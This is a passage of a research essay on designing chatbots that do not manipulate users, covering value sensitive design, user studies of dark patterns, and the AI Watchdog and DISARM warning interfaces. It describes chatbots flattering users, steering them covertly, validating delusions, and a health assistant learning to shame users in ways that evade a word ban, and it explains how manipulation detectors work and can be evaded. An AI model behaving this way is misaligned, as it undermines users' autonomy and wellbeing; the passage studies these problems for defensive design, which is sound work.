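Someone also has to write the comparison messages. The company could cheaply prompt the same model to write messages that reveal reasons, but if the model has learned to scold, its comparison messages may scold too. Dietitians could write them for a sample of cases, but they would first have to agree on what counts as revealing a reason.

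### Embedding a value in a system that learns

Design for values assumes that a team can build a value into a product and expect it to stay there, much as a cage keeps its floor area after the builders leave.

According to Van de Poel, a technology embodies a value if its designers designed it to serve that value and, as a result, proper use of it does. A pacemaker meant to promote its wearer's well-being does not embody that value if it is badly designed. He also distinguishes embodied values from those realised in practice, which may depend on misuse or bad luck. Just as one fatal accident does not prove that a self-driving car is unsafe, one shaming message in a million conversations would not prove that the assistant is manipulative. But if users regularly received such messages in ordinary use, the assistant would not embody non-manipulation, whatever its instructions.

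This account partly conflicts with the indifference criterion, because van de Poel requires design intentions for bad values as well as good ones. If the assistant learned in training to shame users and nobody intended it, it would not embody manipulation in his sense, although it could be manipulative in Klenk's. Van de Poel would say that it fails to embody the positive value, and that its designers must redesign it if the harm keeps recurring. The disagreement may matter for assigning blame, but the product team would do the same work either way.

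Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, use an imaginary tax office to show how a system can learn to violate a design requirement. The office trains a neural network to select tax returns for extra scrutiny and requires it to be free from bias. Its designers remove ethnicity from the data, then postcodes, because a postcode can indicate ethnicity. The network may still learn to select people in a biased way that nobody intended or can detect by inspecting it.

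The health assistant could get round a ban on shaming in much the same way. If the company forbids words such as "ashamed" but rewards the model whenever users cancel a takeaway, the model may learn to write, "Your daughter will copy what you eat." That sentence can shame a parent without using a forbidden word, though it may also give the parent a real reason to cancel. Umbrello and van de Poel suggest that the tax office could tell its algorithm to optimise for fairness as well as catching fraud. Similarly, the company could reward messages for showing reasons, but this helps only as far as raters can recognise those reasons.

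Designers can also enforce some rules with ordinary code, which training cannot change. Such code could block any message that draws on purchase history without a notice saying so. No comparably simple program can check whether a message reveals a reason. The hidden-influence requirements are therefore the easiest to enforce, even though the labelled insult satisfies them.

A learning system can also lose values it once embodied, so Umbrello and van de Poel want value sensitive design to cover a product's whole life, with gradual release, monitoring and redesign. Klenk also takes up van de Poel's 2020 call for prolonged monitoring, citing an early Microsoft chatbot that worked well at first but began to misbehave as it adapted to what users told it. Even if an assistant does not retrain itself, its maker may replace the model, rewrite the system prompt or add a memory of past conversations.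 Any of these changes could cause the assistant to shame users again, so the team should repeat its checks after each one. The team should also read a sample of real conversations, but it would have to weigh this against the privacy of what people say about food and health.

Van de Poel, in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, argues that sparing people this work by teaching the assistant to reason about morality itself may produce more unintended consequences and leave people with less control. He prefers responsible experiments and "meta-values" that govern how AI systems may evolve, though he accepts that these may not prevent every bad result.

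### Effective advice and willing users

Shaming might lead people with high blood pressure to eat less salt, in which case a team that removed it would give up a health benefit. Klenk accepts that good effects can sometimes justify manipulation but leaves open how to weigh those effects against the manipulation. In *Manipulation and the ethics of generative AI*, an interview by Lafuente Alcazar and Dokkum, he says that designers should preferably get the same effect without manipulating anyone.

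Van de Poel describes four ways of handling a conflict between values, and they would lead to quite different assistants:

- **Optimising** puts the values on a common scale and looks for the best total. The team would have to decide how much shame a healthier meal is worth, and a sufficiently effective insult would always win.
- **Satisficing** sets a minimum for each value. The assistant might have to improve diets by a certain amount while keeping shaming messages below a certain rate.
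- **Respecification** looks for another adequate reading of the values. If "effective" means that users meet goals they still endorse a month later, and not merely that they cancel orders, some of the conflict may disappear.
- **Innovation** looks for a new design that avoids the conflict, such as an assistant that suggests a less salty version of the dish the user already wants.

Respecification and innovation seem the better places to start, since they may make the sacrifice unnecessary. A little evidence suggests that a gentler design can still work. Stanford HAI's *An AI Health Coach Could Change Your Mindset* describes Bloom, an exercise app with a language-model coach that helps users identify their own goals. People who had the coach increased their physical activity by about as much as people who used the app without any language-model features, and their attitudes to exercise changed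 noticeably. But this comparison did not include a pushier coach, so it does not show how much physical activity, if any, is lost by leaving pressure out.

Klenk mentions people who would willingly adopt a health assistant that uses effective but manipulative tactics, and leaves open whether that would be legitimate. The three definitions differ on whether such an assistant manipulates its users at all. A user who has chosen a "strict coach" setting knows what to expect, so little is hidden from her, but her shame may still bypass deliberation. Under the indifference criterion, the message would probably remain manipulative, because even if she has a good reason to want a strict coach, the message does not show her a reason to skip tonight's meal. The remaining question would be whether her consent makes the manipulation permissible.

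Consent can plausibly do this in some cases, much as people hire a personal trainer to shout at them. The setting should be off by default, easy to turn off, and explicit about the tactics it allows, because a user who agrees to blunt reminders has not thereby agreed to remarks about their children. It would be a poor choice for anyone at risk of an eating disorder. The assistant also must not talk users into it, because consent obtained that way would do little to justify the tactics. Klenk imagines an AI system that persuades its users that covert influence is legitimate persuasion, and argues that designers should not simply revise their theory of manipulation to match what those users now believe.

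An optional setting might also settle a conflict between users. Van de Poel describes a VSD method in which designers avoid "value dams", which are features that some stakeholders strongly oppose. Shaming would probably be a value dam as a default but perhaps not as an option. Van de Poel warns against settling such disputes by negotiation alone, because the compromise may reflect the views of whoever has the most power.

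### Designers at work

All of this assumes that designers can translate values into features. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) observed 18 designers attempting this. All had at least two years of professional experience, but only four had designed AI products professionally. Each picked one value from a list of ten, which included autonomy, privacy and trust but omitted non-manipulation. They then used generative AI, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to help them sketch an AI tool for designers, set three years in the future. They had 20 minutes, thought aloud as they worked, and afterwards gave a 45-minute interview.

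Sixteen of the 18 designers struggled to turn their chosen value into concrete ideas. One wanted to support creativity but could not work out what that meant for an interface. Thirteen accepted the AI's suggestions too early, partly because technical language made them sound authoritative. Efficiency was the most popular choice, and the AI tools handled it fluently. Designers who picked other values often had to rephrase them before the tools produced anything useful. One sketch built around autonomy gave users no visible way to override the system.

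The designers were better at noticing harm. One felt that the AI's proposals for user agency offered "the appearance of choice without real agency", but could not explain exactly what was wrong. This is mildly encouraging for non-manipulation, because it is the absence of something bad. It might help a team to start from messages that seem wrong, such as the one about shame, and then identify the norm they violate. Designers who deliberately paused before accepting a suggestion also found problems they had missed at first.

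Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues stress that the exercise was not a full VSD process, since it involved no stakeholders and no repeated investigations. It also had no comparison group working without AI, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty came from the tools rather than the task. Twenty minutes was also very little time for the task, which philosophers are still working on.

A better test would take a real product through conceptual, empirical and technical work and then measure whether it manipulates people. No published project with generative AI appears to have done this. The closest may be an AI lifestyle assistant for couples who have decided to have a child, which Klenk describes in his interview with Lafuente Alcazar and Dokkum. His team was interviewing prospective users about manipulation, to guide the design and to improve the team's concept of it, but does not seem to have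 published results.

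## Stakeholder studies of chatbot users

Value sensitive design uses empirical investigations to check whether people see a product the way its designers do. Four recent studies collected people's judgements that could guide the design of a chatbot, but only one included direct questions about manipulation.

### Recognising manipulative replies

*The Siren Song of LLMs* reports interviews with 34 people aged 18 to 29 who had each used a chatbot at least five times in the previous month. The researchers first examined 482 reported incidents involving chatbots and language models, which helped them settle on eleven dark patterns. They then wrote a scenario for each pattern, with a neutral and a manipulative reply to the same user. In one scenario, a user asks what colour of light would help them fall asleep. The neutral reply recommends warm colours, while the manipulative one also lists night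 lights to buy, with prices.

The interviewers did not reveal that one reply in each pair contained a dark pattern. They asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, which reply people preferred, and who was responsible for any manipulation. If someone noticed nothing, the interviewer explained the pattern before continuing.

Most of the 34 participants spotted the blatant cases. Thirty-one noticed the product recommendations, 31 objected to a chatbot whose role-play with a 14-year-old turned sexual, and 29 noticed a chatbot posing as a licensed counsellor. But only 19 noticed a needlessly long answer, 17 noticed excessive flattery, and 15 saw anything manipulative in a chatbot that passed on the contents of a paywalled article.

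The overall recognition rate is unclear because the published totals conflict. Participants recognised the pattern in 310 of 374 cases (83%) according to one total, but only about 7.5 of the 11 patterns on average (68%) according to another. The counts for individual patterns fit the lower figure better. The higher figure may include people who saw the manipulation only after the interviewer had explained it.

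Even 68% is probably an overestimate for ordinary use, because the interviewers asked about manipulation and showed a neutral reply for comparison. Users in live conversations have neither aid and rarely flag manipulation.

The researchers decided in advance which replies were manipulative, so the score measures agreement with them, and a low score does not necessarily mean that people failed to notice something. This measure seems fair for the fake counsellor but more doubtful for the paywalled article, where the main victim may be the publisher and a reader could reasonably deny that the chatbot was manipulating *them*. Designers should therefore find out why people did not object before concluding that they need training or warnings.

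The interviews give some of those reasons. Some participants focused on whether the reply answered the question and paid little attention to its tone. Others trusted the chatbot more than themselves. One of them said she would have believed its claim that she was in the top 1–2% for intelligence. Many considered praise and long answers normal for a chatbot. How well people thought they understood AI was not clearly related to how much they recognised.

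The setting probably matters as well. The psychologists Magda Osman and Christos Bechlivanidis (2021), in *Public Perceptions of Manipulations on Behavior Outside of Awareness*, asked lay people about influences that work without a person noticing, in settings such as marketing and therapy. Participants' judgements of how far people were manipulated, and how much free choice remained, varied with the setting. The chatbot interviews cannot separate the effect of the setting from that of the tactic, because each dark pattern appeared in only one scenario. People may have caught the product recommendations so often because they expect manipulation from anyone selling something, and might have been less suspicious of the same tactic in a conversation about grief. The same chatbot can be used for both shopping and emotional support, so its designers would need to test a tactic in each setting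 where it might appear.

Participants also disagreed about what users could do. Some planned to tell the chatbot that they did not want advertising, or to check its claims elsewhere. Others thought a user could do little except stop using the chatbot. In the fake counsellor scenario, 22 people blamed the company, eight blamed the model and two blamed the user. Designers could conclude that most people do not think it is their job to watch for deception, at least when the deception is serious.

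### Values in a survey and in daily use

A designer can ask people which values they want a chatbot to respect, instead of showing them manipulative text. *Who Controls the Conversation?* reports a survey of this kind, with 109 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. They read an explanation of system prompts and saw real examples. For three of seven topics, such as the chatbot's role or its style of communication, they picked up to five important values from a list of thirteen. They then rated the importance of all thirteen for system prompts in general.

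Privacy had the highest average rating, 4.7 out of 5, and almost 80% of participants called it extremely important. Human welfare and freedom from bias had the next highest averages, and trust, accountability and informed consent also averaged above 4. Autonomy, the value that manipulation is most often said to violate, averaged no higher than 4. Participants rated each value separately instead of ranking them, so they could call everything important, and no value averaged below 3.3.

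Non-manipulation was not on the list, so the results do not show that users care little about it. People could have expressed a concern about manipulation by choosing trust or freedom from bias. One participant feared that companies would "manipulate the AI to give answers that would benefit the companies". Others objected to instructions that seemed hidden or that limited what users could do.

The ratings are also of little help in deciding what to build. When participants divided 100 points among possible benefits of system prompts, and did the same for risks, they gave the most to reducing bias and creating bias, respectively. Someone who wants a chatbot to be free from bias may welcome or fear an instruction about it, depending on who writes the instruction and what they consider biased. The team still has to decide what freedom from bias means, as it does with privacy in van de Poel's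 example of a health app.

Participants gave more usable answers when asked about particular features. About 89% wanted system prompts to be transparent, at least in certain situations, and 79% wanted some influence over them. Only 8% wanted to edit them without restriction. Many preferred to set preferences or choose from prepared options, and some worried that full control would let people remove safeguards. A design team could put a summary of the system prompt in the settings, let users open the full text from there, and offer a few adjustable preferences. Users could then see an instruction to keep them talking, for example, but not a tendency to flatter that the model learned in training.

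Surveys of this kind ask people about a mechanism most of them have never seen. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio et al., 2026) started from people's own conversations instead. Its 12 participants, recruited through academic networks, all used language models to help with research. Before attending a workshop, they kept a diary of moments when an AI system's response did not fit the situation, noting what they had asked for, what went wrong and what they did about it. In four workshops of about three hours each, small groups discussed which values had been at stake, agreed on a goal, and sketched something better using pictures and interface parts such as sliders.

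Most diary entries described failures rather than manipulation, such as models inventing sources, giving mostly American examples in answer to a general question, or calling code "bulletproof" when it didn't work. In one entry that came closer to manipulation, a researcher planning a study with vulnerable people asked ChatGPT about handling participants' distress. ChatGPT suggested that excluding people in a mental health crisis was inconsistent with the researcher's "lived experience" approach. Whatever its cause, this answer made the researcher's own commitments a reason to run a riskier study.

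Ideas from the workshops included a world map showing where the material in an answer came from, a guide to when the model was likely to be useful, and a daily usage limit. Arzberger and colleagues describe four roles that users might take: adjusting the model, working out how it interprets the world, deciding when not to use it, and helping a community develop shared norms. One participant, however, had no interest in learning prompting tricks, and the researchers warn against making users responsible for repairing systems they did not build.

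Participants often struggled to identify the value at stake in an incident and to turn that value into a feature. Several of their designs lacked any description of how they would work. Professional designers had similar trouble in the study by Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues, so the problem is not unique to users. Still, the participants' difficulty suggests that users help more by reporting incidents than by writing requirements.

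A diary of this kind can also miss manipulation. Arzberger and colleagues found that people's values became visible mainly when something broke down or felt uncomfortable. A user would probably record a health assistant shaming her, but she might not record it steering her with well-timed compliments, because nothing would have seemed wrong.

### Approval as evidence

One participant's response to a scenario in *The Siren Song of LLMs* raises concerns about relying on users' judgements. In the scenario, a user tells a chatbot that they have stopped taking their medication and feel they are on a spiritual path. In the manipulative reply, the chatbot says it is proud of them and praises their courage. In the other, it acknowledges their search for meaning but urges them to talk to a healthcare provider. The participant found the manipulative reply "heart-warming" and regarded it as emotional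 and spiritual support. After considering the other reply, she wondered what would happen if the user's decision was wrong, and said she felt deceived by the first.

If the researchers had shown her only the first reply and asked whether she liked it, they would have recorded a satisfied user. Her second judgement seems better because she had more relevant information. Tarsney's test similarly relies on people's informed judgement. A design team could apply this idea with little effort by showing people an alternative reply and explaining what each one was meant to achieve before asking for their opinion. The explanation might sway them, since people in a study may defer to the researcher. The team should therefore record their opinions both before and after it.

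Some participants still preferred the manipulative reply after receiving more information. This happened in 57 (18%) of the 310 cases that the researchers counted as recognised. The figure was 1 in 31 for product recommendations, 8 in 25 for flattery and 10 in 19 for the paywalled article. In the flattery scenario, where a chatbot guesses the user's IQ, one participant preferred the inflated guess because she wanted a number, although she did not entirely believe it. Another described flattery as manipulation, but "not in a bad way".

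Because these participants did not mistake manipulation for help, a designer has less reason to overrule them. Their preference may mean that they consider this manipulation acceptable, which is compatible with Klenk's view that manipulation is not always wrong. It does not show that the reply was free of manipulation, or justify giving everyone the same reply, since the participants were judging a fictional conversation in which they had nothing to lose.

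People's standards may also shift as they use these systems. Klenk imagines an AI system that persuades its users to accept covert influence, but standards could shift without a deliberate campaign. If every chatbot flatters its users, people may come to see flattery as ordinary politeness. Many participants already did, and one said that everyone expects promotions to be part of the business model. Each interview was a single session, so the study cannot show whether these attitudes came from using chatbots or from elsewhere.

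This possibility creates a problem for companies that consult the same users repeatedly. Complaints might fall because the product has improved or because its users have grown used to it. A company could try to tell the difference by asking both long-standing users and newcomers to judge the same set of conversations every year. If only the long-standing users became more lenient, using the product would be a plausible cause, although the change could also come from users who disliked the product leaving.

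Objections are therefore better evidence than approval. When informed people say that a message manipulates them, the team has good reason to investigate, even though those people may be wrong or merely resent an honest answer. A lack of objections does not show that a message is harmless, since some manipulation works because people like it.

### What people value and what is valuable

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits raised a more general version of this problem in *What Values in Design?* (2011). She argued that VSD leaves the concept of a value undetermined and has no explicit ethical theory for resolving conflicts between values. Practitioners risk the naturalistic fallacy, inferring what ought to be the case from what is, when they study what stakeholders care about and then build it into a technology. A survey can show that users enjoy flattery, but a designer needs a further moral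 premise to conclude that a chatbot should flatter them. Manders-Huits held that such premises should be explicit and justified.

Defenders can answer that, according to VSD's founders, moral values have standing whether or not a particular person or group upholds them. Van de Poel likewise separates what people value from what there is good reason to value. Both positions rule out the inference that Manders-Huits feared, but neither includes a procedure for avoiding it, so two teams looking for good reasons could still reach opposite conclusions about flattery.

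In *Why Value Sensitive Design Needs Ethical Commitments* (2018), Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren accepted the criticism that value sensitive design lacks a commitment to an ethical theory. Without one, they argued, practitioners cannot distinguish moral values from preferences or limit the number of values they might consider. They recommended adding a mid-level ethical theory, which is more specific than a general theory such as utilitarianism but still applies to many cases. The principles of medical ethics, such as respecting autonomy and avoiding harm, are at about this level.

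A theory like that would handle the medication scenario well. Praising someone for stopping treatment exposes them to serious harm, so it violates the principle of avoiding harm however warmly users respond. The theory gives a less clear answer about the inflated IQ estimate, where the harm is small and the user knows roughly what is going on. Respect for autonomy might count against the flattery because it distorts her judgement, or in favour of it because she asked for it. The team would still need to define manipulation and decide when people can consent to it.

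In *Is It Possible to Make Chatbots Virtuous?*, Lad, Conwill and Scheirer (2026) started with an ethical theory, Catholic social teaching, whose principles include human dignity and concern for the poor. They worked out what each principle meant for language models. They then examined existing models for features that upheld or violated the principles and wrote five design patterns, which are reusable solutions to common design problems. One, "Anti-Anthropomorphic AI", would make chatbots less human-like.

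The researchers interviewed 13 people with a background in computing or a related field about the patterns. They removed the virtues and expected consequences from the pattern descriptions to avoid biasing the answers. Each participant described how a pattern might improve language models or fail to, and judged whether its overall effect would be positive, negative or ambivalent. Nine expected the anti-anthropomorphic pattern to do more good than harm, and the other four were ambivalent. The most popular pattern, "Rights Reinforcement", received 12 positive judgements, although participants worried that its ethical guardrails might block legitimate work such as a police investigation.

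The objections are probably more useful to a designer than the scores. One participant suggested that reminding people they are dealing with a computer could lead them to trust it more, which would strengthen the influence the reminder is meant to weaken. Lad and colleagues could not test this because they did not build a chatbot, but a team could test it with real users before adopting such reminders.

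The study also shows a drawback of Jacobs and Huldtgren's advice. Adopting a tradition gives designers grounds for rejecting a popular feature, but someone has to choose which tradition. All three researchers and 11 of the 13 participants were Catholic, and the other two participants were Protestant. The participants' approval is therefore weak evidence of how people with other beliefs would see the patterns. Even within this group, one participant pointed out that his ethics might differ from someone else's and that guardrails influence how people use a system. Stating the theory at least lets outsiders see what they disagree with. A team that claims only to follow its users also makes moral choices, such as whom to ask.

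### Missing stakeholders

Manders-Huits also complained that VSD has no clear method for identifying stakeholders. In these studies, convenience seems to have largely determined who took part. Researchers recruited through social media, academic networks, university channels and a website for paid participants. None of the four studies included children, even though one of the scenarios involved a 14-year-old. The interviews about dark patterns had no participants over 29, and only five of the 109 people in the survey were 65 or older. Both the interviews and the survey required fluent English.

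They also required participants to have experience with chatbots. This is sensible if participants must judge what is normal, but it excludes people who avoid chatbots or gave them up after a bad experience. People who quit because a chatbot pressured them might be a designer's best source of information about manipulation.

The studies probably also miss people with serious mental illness, since none set out to recruit them. *LLM Use for Mental Health* provides some evidence about this group. It analysed about 38,000 English-language social media posts, which a language model labelled by mental health condition, sentiment and values. Posts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) were mostly positive, with an average sentiment score of 0.72, and often described practical help with organising thoughts or daily routines. Posts about schizophrenia and related conditions averaged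 −0.57 and frequently described confusion, fear, or a chatbot that appeared to validate delusional thinking.

The posts cannot show how often this happens, because most people do not write publicly about their illness and some of the posts may come from relatives or commentators. But they illustrate why an average rating is a poor basis for design, since the same agreeable manner could help thousands of people plan their day and endanger a few who are losing touch with reality. Those few may also be the least able to report the problem to a researcher, because a chatbot that confirms their delusion will seem to them to be telling the truth.

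Indirect stakeholders are also missing. *The Siren Song of LLMs* mentions a 75-year-old man in China whose attachment to an AI companion almost ended his marriage, but the study had no participants his age and did not seek out people in his wife's position. A chatbot study comparable to the Friedman team's survey of passers-by would interview the partners, parents and carers of heavy users, who might notice a change that the user now sees as normal. It would need the users' consent, because the interviewees could hardly discuss the users' chatbot use without revealing private conversations.

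## How AI Watchdog and DISARM warn users

A real chatbot does not show users a neutral reply next to a manipulative one, so they have no comparison to alert them to the manipulation. In 2026, two research teams tested interfaces that point out manipulation during the conversation. In both experiments, people who received warnings followed the chatbot less. These results are encouraging, but they do not show that people who know about manipulation can usually resist it.

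### AI Watchdog

AI Watchdog is a cartoon dog that appears beside a chat window. After every reply, the software sends the user's message and the chatbot's answer to a second language model, Llama-3.3-70B, whose instructions define five dark patterns. This "turn-level classifier" classifies one exchange at a time. If it detects a dark pattern, the dog barks, and the interface names the suspected pattern and shows a question that prompts the user to think again. AI Watchdog does not change the reply or tell the user what to decide.

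The five patterns come from DarkBench, a test for language models. To try out the interface, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to produce each pattern at fixed points in a conversation:

- **Sycophancy:** the chatbot pays the user an empty compliment and then makes a suggestion.
- **Brand bias:** it describes one option warmly and at length, and the alternative in a single plain sentence.
- **Anthropomorphisation:** it claims a human memory or sensation, such as remembering the smell of bread.
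- **Sneaking:** it brings up a topic the user never raised, as if it followed from the question.
- **Harmful generation:** it encourages something risky, such as putting clients' names in a presentation.

The 150 participants, all in the United States, planned a week in Paris with this chatbot and then researched a work presentation about social media. Ten of its 28 replies contained a scripted dark pattern, and participants made a choice after each one. For example, the chatbot praised a hotel that had lower ratings and a higher price than one nearby, and participants chose between the two. The researchers counted choosing the option the chatbot favoured as compliance. Participants could also flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern.

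The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses, then randomly assigned 30 people to each of five conditions. They expected immediate warnings to work best if people had to type a response before continuing, because making people stop and think had reduced over-reliance on AI in simpler, one-off decisions.

| Condition | Compliance | Dark patterns flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
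| Briefing on the five patterns beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a dark pattern | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Immediate warnings that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Immediate warnings that required a written response | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warnings reduced compliance by a statistically significant amount. With them, 13% of participants chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of those who had no help.

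The briefings lowered compliance by about 12 percentage points, but an experiment with 30 people per group can easily miss a real effect of that size, so the results do not show that briefings fail. The two kinds of immediate warning also did not differ significantly from each other, so the results do not show that forced reflection backfires. Still, designers have a reason to test a compulsory text box before adding one. The researchers suggest that writing a response may use up attention that people need to judge the message, but they did not measure attention.

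Following a suggestion was not always a mistake, since a suggestion that comes after an empty compliment may still be good. *AI Watchdog* does not compare these choices with the ones participants made after ordinary replies. That comparison could show whether the warnings made people more selective or just more likely to reject any suggestion. The hotel result is more convincing because the favoured hotel was worse on both price and ratings.

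### DISARM

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that gives users much more information, including the tactics a chatbot is using and the hidden incentive behind them, such as selling something or making the user dependent.

The team first interviewed 12 people about a prototype. Each participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, then reviewed the transcript with a researcher and explained why they had opened some warnings and ignored others. The prototype had a panel beside the chat that listed every tactic and incentive identified so far. Participants found it overwhelming and rarely used it, so the team replaced it with a short summary that users can open when they want. Small tags under individual messages were more popular. One participant had sensed that "it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and the tags made this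 clearer. The team kept the prototype's highlighting of manipulative phrases within each message because participants wanted to see which words were manipulative. It also delayed the first warning, which some participants had received before they finished reading the message it was about. All 12 were aged 22 to 35 and had a degree or were studying for one, so the design may suit other people less well.

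In the final version, a notice interrupts the conversation after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. After that, a tag under each suspect message labels the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users who click on the message see the manipulative phrase, the specific tactic, a sentence on how it may be affecting them, and the incentive it may serve. A summary counts the tactics and incentives so far and describes what a healthier assistant would have done.

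In the experiment, 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice on topics such as work or privacy. The team adapted this chatbot from one described in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026). The chatbot tried to move participants towards a harmful belief, for example that overworking can improve their lives, without revealing that it had an aim. Participants rated their agreement with the belief from 0 to 100 before the conversation and again after sending at least seven messages. Agreement rose by 15.3 points without DISARM and by 3.3 points with it, a 78% smaller increase.

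Part of the rise in both groups may be due to chance, because the team offered people topics on which they had given low ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to go up when people answer again. This does not affect the 12-point difference between the groups. That difference could still be somewhat inflated, because people who have just learned that a chatbot is manipulating them may not want to admit that the manipulation worked.

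### Why the results differ in size

The 78% reduction in belief shift is not comparable to AI Watchdog's 25% relative reduction in compliance, from 71.7% to 53.7%. Someone the chatbot did not influence should end up with roughly the same belief they started with, so belief shift without manipulation should be close to zero. But people would have accepted some suggestions without any manipulation. If they would have accepted half of them anyway, the dark patterns added only about 22 percentage points, and the warnings removed 18 of those. The share they would have accepted anyway is unknown because no group in the experiment used an honest chatbot.

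Statisticians often compare such results by dividing the difference between two groups by the typical spread of individual scores. This gives 0.50 for DISARM and about 0.95 for AI Watchdog, which reverses the order. AI Watchdog's figure is probably too high, because only a large difference reaches significance in such small groups. Its compliance scores also average ten choices per person, which reduces their random spread and so raises the figure. The two experiments do not show which interface protects people better.

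The manipulation also differed. DISARM's chatbot pursued a harmful aim throughout the conversation, and the team chose the eight topics on which people had moved most in the earlier study. AI Watchdog's chatbot used five unrelated tricks with no common purpose. DISARM probably had more influence to counteract. A warning can also expose more when the chatbot has a persistent aim, because users who know that a chatbot is pushing them to work longer hours can discount whatever it says in favor of doing so.

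It is less clear how much DISARM's detailed explanations contributed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that campaigned for a policy. The chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. Almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI system, so the label added little information. Also disclosing the chatbot's persuasive aim and its instructions reduced the shift to 6.3 points.

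A warning can work without telling users the chatbot's specific aim. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a chatbot, some participants read a few sentences warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Across both experiments, warnings reduced attitude change by about half. In the second, the researchers also told one group which side the chatbot would argue for, which had no detectable additional effect.

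Much of DISARM's benefit may therefore come from its opening notice rather than its tags and explanations. Smith and colleagues tested all the features together, so their experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. This matters because a general warning requires no classifier and no knowledge of hidden aims. However, it may be less effective outside politics. People have often heard the other side of a political argument, whereas someone asking how to invest their savings may not know what the chatbot is leaving out.

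DISARM also relied on information that a real monitor would not have. Before each reply, the chatbot recorded which tactic and incentive it planned to use, and the interface based its disclosures on that plan. Smith and colleagues call this an "oracle" design and chose it to study disclosure separately from detection. They had tried a classifier that saw only the conversation, but it agreed with human judges barely more often than chance. The two human judges agreed with each other only moderately. The 78% figure therefore shows how well disclosure can work when the system already has the chatbot's plan.

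AI Watchdog's classifier worked from the text alone and agreed with the script on about 80% of replies. But its task was easier because the researchers told GPT-4o to give the less favoured option exactly one plain sentence, and told the classifier to look for several sentences about one option and one about the other. A company that wanted to promote a hotel could leave the better one out, which wouldn't fit that pattern.

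Even a good detector of manipulative language might not identify the conversations that influence people most. Shen and colleagues applied detection methods from earlier research to 1,035 conversations in which they had measured belief change. Most of the scores barely correlated with how far people's beliefs moved. The strongest correlation was only 0.14, for a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5. A detector may flag manipulative phrases that change nobody's mind and miss subtle steering that works.

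### Noticing and resisting

Warnings assume that informed users can protect themselves. The AI Watchdog experiment did not show that people notice manipulation first and then resist it. Eighty per cent of participants flagged no dark patterns. The two briefed groups flagged the most, but the group with dismissible warnings complied least, even though it flagged hardly more than people who had no help. Afterwards, that group did not report seeing more dark patterns than the others.

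The flag button is an imperfect measure of what people noticed, since someone who has just seen the dog bark has little reason to click a flag as well. This does not explain the low ratings afterwards. Perhaps people dismissed the alerts as mistakes but became a little more careful anyway.

People can also notice manipulation without resisting it. Participants flagged claims of human memories or sensations more than any other pattern, 14% of the time, but still followed 73% of the suggestions that came with them. *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 406 people about dark patterns on websites and found that respondents were generally aware of the influence, but that this awareness did not equip them to oppose it. Labels on sponsored products also seem to give shoppers too little protection, according to *Commercial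 Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026).

DISARM's users trusted the chatbot's good intentions less than the other group did, averaging 3.5 compared with 5.0 on a seven-point scale. They also intended to follow its advice less, but the gap was smaller, at 3.2 compared with 4.2. The team classified all 1,927 messages that DISARM's users sent and found no resistance in about 40% of them. In the rest, users disputed the chatbot's statements roughly six times as often as they questioned its motives.

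People can write "ok thank you" to a chatbot and then ignore its advice, so a cooperative message does not necessarily mean that the chatbot has persuaded them. On average, DISARM's users barely changed their beliefs. Those who cooperated more tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim, but they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

People do much worse without any help. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on whether people rely less on an AI system that gives bad advice. Participants adjusted only when researchers told them the right answers. Otherwise, a model that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Someone who asks a chatbot about a career or a relationship may not learn for years, if ever, whether the advice was good.

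The assumption therefore holds only partly. Many people can resist a chatbot's steering if someone warns them that it may be happening, but they are poor at noticing it themselves. Being able to name the tactic seems neither necessary nor sufficient for resisting it.

### False alarms, distrust and habituation

The experiments tested these warnings under unusually favourable conditions, because more than a third of AI Watchdog's test replies were manipulative. For users with dismissible warnings, the classifier caught almost nine of the ten scripted patterns and raised about four false alarms over the 18 ordinary replies, so about two-thirds of the alerts were correct. If only one reply in 50 were manipulative and the classifier were just as accurate, a thousand replies would produce about 17 correct alerts and 220 false ones. Users would probably learn to ignore the warnings, or begin to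 distrust a chatbot that was nearly always honest.

The evidence suggests that short, general warnings cause little distrust. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's trust in generative AI after such warnings. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot used evidence to argue people out of conspiracy beliefs. Telling them that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, so people can apparently still accept a good argument after a warning.

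DISARM may also affect how much people trust AI assistants in general. By the end of the study, after everyone had learned about the manipulation, DISARM users had become less likely to believe that AI assistants have users' best interests at heart, while this belief hardly changed in the other group. Whether such doubt is healthy or harmful depends on how many assistants have hidden aims. Neither team tested its interface with an honest chatbot, which would show whether mistaken warnings lead people to reject good advice.

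People may also get used to warnings, as they did to the cookie requests that Friedman's team studied. Neither experiment could show this, because each was a single session of about half an hour. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, followed computer users for three weeks and found that they heeded security warnings much less over time. The decline was considerably smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing. The dog in AI Watchdog, by contrast, always behaves the same way so that users recognise the signal, although the questions it displays vary. Familiar warnings may even reassure people. Some participants in *The Transparency Trap* (2026) took standard AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty.

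### Who runs the monitor and who does the work

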